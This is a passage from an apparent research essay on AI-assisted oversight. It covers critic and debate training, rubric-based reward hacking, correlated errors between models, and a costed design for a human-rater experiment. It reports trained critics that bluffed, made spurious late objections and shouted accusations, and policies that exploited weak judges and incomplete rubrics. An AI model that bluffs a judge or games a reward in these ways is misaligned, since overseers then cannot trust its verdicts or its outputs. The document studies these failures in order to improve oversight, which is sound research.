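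Failure to recognize errors does not fully explain the critic's problem. In a separate experiment, the team froze the policy and trained only the critic, using the true answers. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so correctly, but it progressed slowly when rewarded for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict. The team suggests that the judge may have been too inconsistent to learn from, or too resistant to changing its verdict. In either case, a model that can identify a wrong solution can still struggle to convince the judge, while a trick that works on the judge is rewarded immediately.

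Tricks worked better on a weaker judge. The critic turned to the bluffs described earlier, and when the policy could reply, it used capital letters and accusations of its own. The judge's verdicts still improved, and its written evaluations discussed the mathematics more. The exchange seems to have helped even though neither side argued as its designers had hoped.

The critic in Wells and colleagues' experiment also learned to make spurious objections. In the version where the policy could reply once, the critic first called the solution correct and then condemned it in its final turn, when the policy could no longer answer.

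AI reviewers that nobody has trained to win make some of the same mistakes. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) describes reviewers that invented justifications or "corrected" sound derivations. One asserted, without justification, a formula for placing bishops on a chessboard that gave 42 instead of the correct 38. The weakest reviewer often restated a solution in polished language and endorsed it. The examples were chosen for clarity, so they don't show how often these mistakes occur, but they do show that a false critique is not in itself a sign of displacement. To demonstrate displacement, an experimenter would have to show that false critiques become more common or more effective during training.

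### When false critiques do no harm

The policy's accuracy still rose in the runs by Wells and colleagues. A critic that lowers approval equally for all solutions to a problem doesn't change their ranking.

This protection fails if bluffs work better against some solutions than others. For example, the judge might reject 70% of right solutions that spell out every step, because each step gives the critic something to attack, but only 50% of wrong solutions that state little more than an answer. The policy would then earn more approval for short wrong solutions than for detailed right ones.

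The harm from a dishonest critic also depends on how the critic is used after training. Wells and colleagues expect that developers would typically use only the policy's solutions, with no debate afterwards, so a dishonest critic would do little harm if the solutions are good. A developer who gave the critic to human raters would be giving them an assistant trained to win arguments. In the experiments by Wells and colleagues and by DeepMind, the same model played both policy and critic. Neither team measured whether a model that learns to bluff as a critic becomes less honest in its other work.

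### Blind spots that policy and assistant share

Using a copy of the policy as its critic ensures the critic is about as capable as the policy. But the critic may accept the policy's mistakes as correct, because it would make the same ones.

To measure this, researchers have to allow for the agreement that accuracy alone produces. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they match on 82%. A standard measure, error consistency, is

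(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two models actually match on 91% of questions, the result is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, refined this measure so that two different wrong answers no longer count as agreement. They then had nine AI judges, working without an answer key, mark written answers to 8,707 difficult questions.

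All nine judges favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own. After controlling for each model's actual accuracy, the correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and the score the judge gave it was between 0.35 and 0.65. One large Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

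The problem seems to grow as models improve. Goel and colleagues found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the strongest correlations among accurate models and among models that share a developer or architecture. Using a critic from another company may not solve the problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters, but that range comes from other research. Some of the models' correlation may also come from the questions, since an unexpected event makes everyone wrong in the same direction.

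Whether the judge and the critic miss the same errors matters more under optimization than an average suggests. Suppose the judge misses 20% of the policy's wrong answers and the critic misses 10%. Then 2% of wrong answers get past both if their misses are independent, but 10% do if the judge also misses everything the critic misses. By the rule Lyu and colleagues found for unassisted judges, an error that gets through five times as often would be exploited after about a fifth as many training steps.

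A critic from a different model family can reduce the overlap. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026), a checker of the same size from another family detected errors on a broad test of knowledge as well as a much stronger checker did. On trivia questions a stronger checker helped more, and on school mathematics the gap in capability made no clear difference. A second review by the same model also finds new defects. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), when one model reviewed the same work twice, only 52.2% of the defects it found appeared in both reviews.

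None of these studies optimized a policy against the checker. The DeepMind critic that learned to classify solutions shows that closely related models can catch one another's errors, at least in mathematics. But those solutions came from a frozen policy, so optimization could not push it toward the errors the critic missed.

### Arguments too tangled to refute

A critic can correctly call an answer wrong and still lose the debate because it cannot find the mistake. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update* (2020). In their tests with human debaters and judges, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate.

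They illustrate it with a huge number, the product of two primes. A quick test proves the number is not prime, but finding its factors would take far too long. A dishonest debater says the number is prime because it has no factor below some value X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false but not which one. Splitting the range again repeats the difficulty. The prime-counting debate described earlier avoided this because its debaters could compute every count.

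The judge can't reject all long arguments, because honest and dishonest ones can look the same. In both cases, one side says there is probably a flaw somewhere, and every step the judge checks is correct. If one step in a 1,000-step argument is wrong, checking a step at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it. Barnes and Christiano think a judge could learn to distrust the argument about factors, but they could construct less obvious versions for all the physics questions they studied. People built these arguments deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show how often a policy would arrive at them through training.

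*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that the critic no longer has to find the flaw. One AI, the prover, divides its claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. The prover then has to choose a subclaim whose probability is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim, and a person judges only the last subclaim.

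Suppose the prover hides one false subclaim among ten, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever subclaim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only ten percentage points, and the prover's reward is small. If the prover repeats the trick in the next round, the error shrinks to about one percentage point.

But an estimator could defeat honest arguments in the same way, by expressing a little doubt about everything, so the method needs arguments that can survive a few errors. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong. If two thirds of the studies of a drug support it, a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong before the majority changed, so ρ is 4. If all 100 steps of an argument must be correct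 for its conclusion to hold, ρ is 100.

The proof also assumes that an honest prover can answer every subclaim in its own argument. The guarantee against dishonest provers holds on average over many questions, not for each one. The bound on the estimator's computation contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims. For ten subclaims, this factor is about a billion. An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability, and three co-authors later corrected it.

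*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler method. The first debater divides the claim into subclaims and says which are true. The second calculates ρ, the sensitivity of the conclusion to mistakes. If ρ is above an agreed limit, the first debater loses. Otherwise, the second picks a subclaim at random, favoring those that matter most, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

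A false claim then has at least a 1/ρ chance of leading to a false subclaim at each level, or at least 1/ρ^d over d levels. With ρ = 4 and three levels, the chance of exposing the false claim in one debate is at least 1 in 64, so about 190 debates give a 95% chance of exposing it at least once. If each claim has 99 subclaims, checking everything would take about 970,000 human judgments. The guarantee holds for every question, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does.

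The new method covers the same class of stable arguments as the old one. Li and colleagues also prove that no method can work with substantially fewer human judgments if it can only ask people for verdicts and uses no information about how people reach those verdicts.

These methods reject true claims when the only available arguments for them are fragile. That is safer than accepting false claims, but it excludes many true ones. A program with 100 functions can fail because of a single time-zone bug, so "every function is correct" is as fragile as an argument can be. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having the programmer supply many overlapping tests, so that the conclusion does not depend on any one test. Both proofs also define the human verdict on the last small claim as correct, so neither method would catch an error that most people share. Neither paper trains any models.

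### Written criteria can be gamed too

A rubric, or written list of scoring criteria, helps a judge much as a critic does, by replacing one large question with several small ones. It can fail because the judge misapplies a criterion or because the list omits something. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated these failures by training policies on medical and science questions and checking them with three stronger AI judges from different developers.

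With a weak training judge, the policy increasingly exploited the judge's mistakes. Early in training, the three stronger judges unanimously rejected 39% of the criteria that the medical policy had newly won credit for, and later they rejected 65%. For science, the share rose from 63% to 75%. With a better training judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not grow. Both training judges made the same kinds of mistakes, such as giving credit when only half of a two-part requirement was met, but the weaker one made about seven times as many.

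The rubric still had gaps when a better judge applied it. When the three stronger judges used the rubric, they preferred the trained medical policy's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubric, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. The trained policy's answers were more complete, but they were also less accurate and much less concise. It is easier to list what a good answer should contain than every way it could go wrong, and about 90% of the rubric's weight went to including something, with only 9% for being correct or leaving something out.

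*Rubric Dropout* tests a simple defence that ignores a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step so that the policy cannot rely on any one of them. On science questions, the largest model's true quality peaked near step 200 with or without dropout. By step 600 it had fallen 21.5 points without dropout, 18.0 with 30% dropout and 16.4 with 50%.

This is a rare example of a flatter decline without a later peak. Under Gao and colleagues' formulas, that combination would require a lower peak, but here the peak was slightly higher with dropout (about 70% against 67.5%). The comparison uses training steps instead of KL distance. The judge that measured quality also used a rubric, so it could have missed anything the rubric left out.

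### Is displacement progress?

The rubric experiments give the optimistic view some support. Replacing the weak judge with the better one reduced the loss in overall quality, rated without the rubric on a seven-point scale, from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. Exploitation had moved, and the policy was better as a result, though still worse than before training.

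An assistant's failures can also be easier to notice than a rater's, because others can inspect a written critique, while a rater who is taken in by a confident tone leaves no record of it. Without knowing the correct answers, a program can check whether a quotation is genuine, count words, or flag when the critic starts winning every time. DeepMind's team noticed that its critic's critiques were getting longer and fixed the problem with a limit.

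But fewer errors do not guarantee a better policy. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) compared two corrections that removed the same number of errors from an automatic checker, and the resulting policies differed by up to 38 percentage points in true accuracy. A single remaining error can do great harm if training makes it common, as with the time-zone fault in the earlier example.

Displacement can also remove a warning sign. A developer who saw only the medical policy's rubric scores would have concluded that training had worked, even with three excellent judges applying the rubric. Similarly, when a critic labels a wrong answer correct, a rater who would otherwise have doubted the answer and looked again may accept it.

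Some warning signs detect one kind of failure but miss another. Mahmoud and colleagues had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less probability it assigned to those answers without the rubric. This difference normally shrinks as the policy learns what the rubric rewards. With the weak judges, it stopped shrinking midway through training, around when the stronger judges' scores peaked, while the weak judges' scores kept rising. A developer could use this plateau to decide when to stop training. But the difference measures only progress toward the rubric, so it can't reveal that the rubric is incomplete.

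*Checking the Checkers* (2026) recommends measuring a checker's errors on the policy's own outputs as training proceeds, and lists exploitation of the reference measure itself as an unsolved problem. For an assisted rater, following this recommendation means repeatedly having someone else closely examine outputs that both the assistant and the rater approved. This outside check is most needed when the policy and critic make the same mistake. A critic that bluffs, or insists on a flaw it cannot find, at least produces a visible dispute, but a shared mistake produces agreement, and the record looks the same as if the answer were right.

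## What experiment with human raters could tell the three answers apart?

Nobody appears to have trained one policy for the approval of people working alone and another for the approval of people with an AI assistant, then compared the two. Two studies have done much of the groundwork. Wen and colleagues had people judge a policy's outputs before and after training, and Kenton and colleagues trained policies with and without a critic, but used an AI judge instead of people. Combining their approaches could show whether assistance delays the peak, flattens the decline or moves the exploitation to the assistant.

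### Two policies and two kinds of rater

The experimenters need a task with an answer key that raters can't see, such as programming problems with hidden tests. One group of raters judges the starting policy's programs without help, and another judges them with the help of an AI critic. The experimenters train a separate reward model on each group's verdicts, then train a copy of the starting policy against each reward model. They save the resulting solo-trained and critic-trained policies at six stages, from the start of training to well past the expected peak.

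New raters of both kinds then judge programs from both policies at every stage, without knowing which policy or stage a program comes from. Both kinds must judge both policies because, if assisted raters saw only the critic-trained policy's programs, a low error rate could mean that the critic helps or just that this policy's mistakes are easier to spot.

A computer can measure true quality without human verdicts by running the hidden tests on thousands of programs from each stage, and so trace its rise and fall closely. The experimenters would need about 6,900 independent programs per policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2.1-point difference between two peaks, like the one Kenton's team found. Judging that many would take people more than 1,100 hours at ten minutes each. It is better to use their time to find out which wrong programs raters approve.

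The reward models are the weak point of this plan, because a policy may learn to exploit a reward model without fooling any people. The experimenters can check for this by comparing the reward models' scores with people's verdicts on the same programs at every stage. Each reward model must also receive whatever its raters saw, including the critique. Otherwise the experiment would repeat the problem in Wen's reading task, where the reward models did not receive the story.

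### What each answer would look like

If assistance only delays overoptimization, the critic-trained policy peaks later than the solo-trained one and then declines just as steeply. In the formulas of Gao and colleagues, α is higher and β is the same. If assistance flattens the decline, β is lower. Both changes delay the peak, so the experimenters have to compare fitted values of β as well as the positions of the peaks.

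To catch displacement, the experimenters should fit the formula to the early stages and write down its predictions for the later stages before looking at those results. A sudden fall below the prediction would suggest that the policy had found a weakness in the critic.

The crossed verdicts give a more direct sign. These hypothetical figures show how many wrong programs each kind of rater approves.

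| Source of the wrong programs | Unassisted raters approve | Assisted raters approve |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 30% | 15% |
| Solo-trained policy, late in training | 60% | 20% |
| Critic-trained policy, late, if the decline is flatter | 35% | 18% |
| Critic-trained policy, late, if the peak is only delayed | 55% | 50% |
| Critic-trained policy, late, if exploitation has moved | 30% | 55% |

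In the last row, the critic still exposes most of the solo-trained policy's errors but misses the critic-trained policy's. Raters would have rejected more of the critic-trained policy's programs without the critic. In the row for a delay, the critic also misses that policy's errors, but raters approve its programs about as often with or without the critic, because the policy has learned to produce faults that are hard for anyone to see.

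The results could easily fall between these two rows. The experimenters could then add a second critic, from another developer, that was not used in training. If it exposes the faults, the policy had learned the first critic's particular blind spots, which is displacement. If it misses them too, delay is more likely, although two critics can share a blind spot.

The comparison also needs the untrained policy as its baseline, because assistance can mislead people before any optimization. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was safe. On questions that the AI model Claude Sonnet got wrong, the majority answer of three unassisted raters was right 36.7% of the time. When raters saw three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short rationale,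 that fell to 20.6%. Only a further fall during training would suggest displacement. For AI judges, Lyu and colleagues accounted for the starting level by counting exploitation only once the share of wrong but accepted outputs was at least five points above its initial level in two consecutive measurements.

### Letting the critic train too

The critic described so far is frozen. A third policy should train with a critic that is also learning, as Kenton's did. Using separate models for the policy and the critic would take twice the memory of using one for both, but the policy's KL distance would then reflect only its own training.

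To find out whether the policy or the critic changed, the experimenters can swap critics. They give raters programs from the starting policy with critiques from the fully trained critic. If raters reject more correct programs than they did with the original critic, the critic has learned to fool people. The experimenters also pair the original critic with programs from the fully trained policy. If the original critic helps raters less than it did at the start, the policy has moved toward errors that this critic misses.

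### Keeping the comparison fair

Shi and colleagues describe their comparisons between assisted and unassisted raters as observational, so something other than the assistance may explain some of the difference. Randomly assigning raters to the two groups would remove this doubt. Any screening should happen before the assignment. Wen's team dropped candidates who blindly agreed with the policy, and doing this only among assisted raters would remove the people most likely to over-rely on the critic. Khan and colleagues selected raters without using the answer key, based on how well they agreed with one another and how well they explained their verdicts.

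Both groups should have ten minutes per program, so that reading a critique takes time away from checking the program, as it would in practice. The experiment must also keep unassisted raters from using AI. Wen's website blocked copying so that people could not paste a program into ChatGPT, and the team rejected candidates whose explanations looked as if a chatbot had written them.

A placebo can show whether the content of a critique matters. Some raters would get a general checklist of the same length, with reminders such as "test an empty list". If they improve as much as raters with real critiques, the critic was only making people more careful. In a small share of cases, the critique should be deliberately wrong, praising a program that fails the tests or inventing a bug in one that passes. How often raters agree with these false critiques measures their reliance on the critic, and repeating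 this with programs from later stages shows whether that reliance changes. The raters' verdicts in these cases must stay out of the training data, and raters must be told beforehand that the critic can be wrong.

Each person should see a problem only once, because someone who has already worked on it will judge the next program written for it better. The experimenters should also finish training before they show raters any programs, and then present programs from all stages in random order. Raters in the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues became more accurate with practice, so if people judged the early programs in January and the late ones in June, practice could hide a growing number of deceptive errors and make the decline look flatter.

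The policies also need a common measure of optimization. They should train at the same learning rate and with the same number of programs per step, unlike Kenton's policies. The experimenters can then plot quality against KL distance and check whether the conclusion also holds when they plot quality against approval. They could also measure optimization by a policy's win rate against other stages of training, as Arnesen and colleagues did for debaters. In this experiment, one fixed panel of raters could compare programs from every stage of both policies.

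The experimenters should also measure accuracy both when the policy chooses its words partly at random and when it always chooses the most probable next word. In Wang's experiments with AI judges, one policy's accuracy after 50 training steps was 23 points higher with random choice but only 3.5 points higher, which could be chance, without it. The policy had become more consistent without clearly becoming better at mathematics. Someone who looked only at the random samples might mistake this for real improvement before the peak.

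Wang's runs also varied widely. Of four runs with the same policy and judge, three reached the 50% level of exploitation at steps 51, 88 and 90, and the fourth had not reached it by step 150. A delay measured from one run per policy would therefore be unreliable, however many people judged the outputs. Three or four runs per policy would be safer, with the human judgments divided among them.

### How many judgments?

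Suppose raters are right about 70% of the time and the experimenters want an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between two groups. The number of judgments each group needs is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / δ²

where p is 0.70 and δ is 0.05. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the 80% chance of detection. The result is about 1,300. If each policy's own kind of rater judges it at six stages, the total is about 15,800 judgments, or some 2,600 hours at ten minutes each.

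Having both kinds of rater judge both policies doubles this to about 31,600 judgments and 5,300 hours. Wen's team had 8,525 judged examples for the reward model specific to the reading task, and Gao's reward models hardly beat chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Two sets of 8,525 training labels add another 2,800 hours, for a total of about 8,100. A third policy with a co-trained critic would add several thousand more hours.

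| Study | Human effort | What people judged |
|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 150 hours | Outputs from before and after training |
| Khan and colleagues | Over 1,000 hours, 6,476 judgments | Debates and consultancies |
| Jain and colleagues | About 6,200 hours over all rounds | A fixed set of sentences |
| Shi and colleagues | 35,613 judgments | A fixed set of questions |
| Proposed, each policy judged by its own kind of rater | 2,600 hours, 15,800 judgments | Two policies at six stages |
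| Proposed, crossed and with training labels | 8,100 hours, 48,700 judgments | The same, plus training data |

(The figure for Jain's team partly counts hours that the researchers advertised, not hours worked.)

The full experiment would therefore be larger than any of these studies, though not by much. At the $15 an hour that Shi's team paid, 8,100 hours would cost about $120,000. Wen's team paid programmers up to $9 per verdict, which could bring the total to about $440,000. Reading-comprehension questions that take three minutes each would need only about 2,400 hours, but they are less like the work developers most need help with.

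These figures are optimistic because the formula treats every judgment as independent. Some raters are better than others, so one person's judgments tend to be right or wrong together. If each rater makes 40 judgments and the correlation between them is only 0.02, comparing assisted with unassisted raters takes 78% more judgments. Recruiting can also be difficult. When Jain's team divided its raters into ten groups, each group had only about 80 active people and supplied about 185 of the 256 hours requested.

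Displacement may take much less rater time to detect than a five-point difference in accuracy. It can be measured by how much more the critic reduces wrong approvals for the solo-trained policy than for the critic-trained one. In the hypothetical table, the critic reduces them by 40 points for the first policy and increases them by 25 for the second, a difference of 65 points. Detecting even a 20-point difference takes only about 200 wrong programs for each of the four combinations of policy and rater. Including as many correct programs, so that raters can't assume every program is wrong, brings the total to 1,600 verdicts, or about 270 hours.

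That covers only one late stage and assumes the trained policies already exist. A group that can afford only part of the experiment should still start with this comparison, because a developer who mistakes relocation for delay will rely on the assistant when it is starting to fail.

### Best-of-n as a first step

Best-of-n requires no training of policies or reward models, and the same verdicts can be reused for every amount of optimization. If each kind of rater judges 32 programs for each of 200 problems, they give 12,800 verdicts in about 2,100 hours, roughly a quarter of the hours the full experiment takes.

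To find the result for any smaller n, the experimenters rank the 32 programs for a problem from least to most approved. If they drew n of these at random, the program in place i from the bottom would be the best of them with probability

C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(32, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With four programs and n = 2, for example, the top program wins half the time, the second a third of the time and the third a sixth. Gao's team used an estimator of this kind because it is less noisy than repeatedly drawing new samples.

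The crossing takes little extra work, since both kinds of rater have already judged every program. The experimenters can select programs by unassisted approval and see how assisted raters judged them, or the reverse. But they can't use the same verdict to select a program and to measure its approval, because a program chosen for a lucky verdict will look better than it is. To measure approval with the same kind of rater they used for selection, they need a second verdict from a new rater.

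Yes-or-no verdicts would leave many programs tied. If the experimenters broke ties at random, accuracy would level off and never fall, as in Iyengar's formula. Wen's raters gave their confidence on a five-point scale, which separates programs better, and averaging several raters would separate them better still, at a higher cost. With 200 problems, the accuracy measured at each n would be uncertain by about three points either way, so the experiment could detect only a large rise and fall.

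Best-of-32 reaches a KL distance of only about 2.5 nats, while reinforcement learning can go much further. An error that the starting policy makes once in 20,000 programs would probably not appear among the 6,400. Under best-of-n, the policy also can't learn a trick that works on every problem, and the critic learns nothing. Reinforcement learning might therefore still produce displacement even if best-of-n showed none. If displacement appeared even at this short distance, the case for trusting a frozen critic in a long training run would be weak.

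### Other ways to save

A pilot could show whether the critic is worth testing. *When does debate help a weak judge?* recommends first checking that the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and that the judge verifies the critic's critiques. Recchia and colleagues recommend a baseline of always accepting the assistant's answer. The pilot should also compare assisted raters with this baseline, which needs no extra raters. A few hundred judgments would be enough to rule out a critic that clearly fails these tests.

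Showing the same programs to assisted and unassisted raters requires fewer judgments, because both groups then see equally hard programs. If the two groups' correctness on the same programs has a correlation of 0.4, each group needs about 800 judgments instead of 1,300. The experimenters can also halve the judging by using the answer key to find the peak first, then having people judge only the start, the peak and one late stage. The highest point on a noisy curve is partly due to chance, so they can avoid overestimating the peak by using half of the problems to find it and the other half to measure it.

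AI judges could replace some of the human raters. If an AI judges every program and people judge a random sample, the experimenters can correct the AI's average by the average difference between AI and human verdicts in the sample. If the correlation between AI and human verdicts is r, this reduces the number of human judgments needed by up to a fraction r². Even the two-test reward in Wen's programming task, which has a correlation of 0.59, could save about 35% of the human judgments.

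The correction works only if people judge a new sample at every stage. The AI's judgments may match people's well on the starting policy's programs but poorly on later ones, especially if the AI also supplied the training reward. An experiment that used only AI judges could be wrong in either direction, because AI judges may miss tricks that people would notice and avoid mistakes that people would make.

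As of early December 2026, no research group appears to have announced an experiment like this. Kenton and colleagues plan to study tasks without answer keys, behaviours such as sycophancy and deception, and ways to improve the debates, but they don't mention replacing the AI judge with people.
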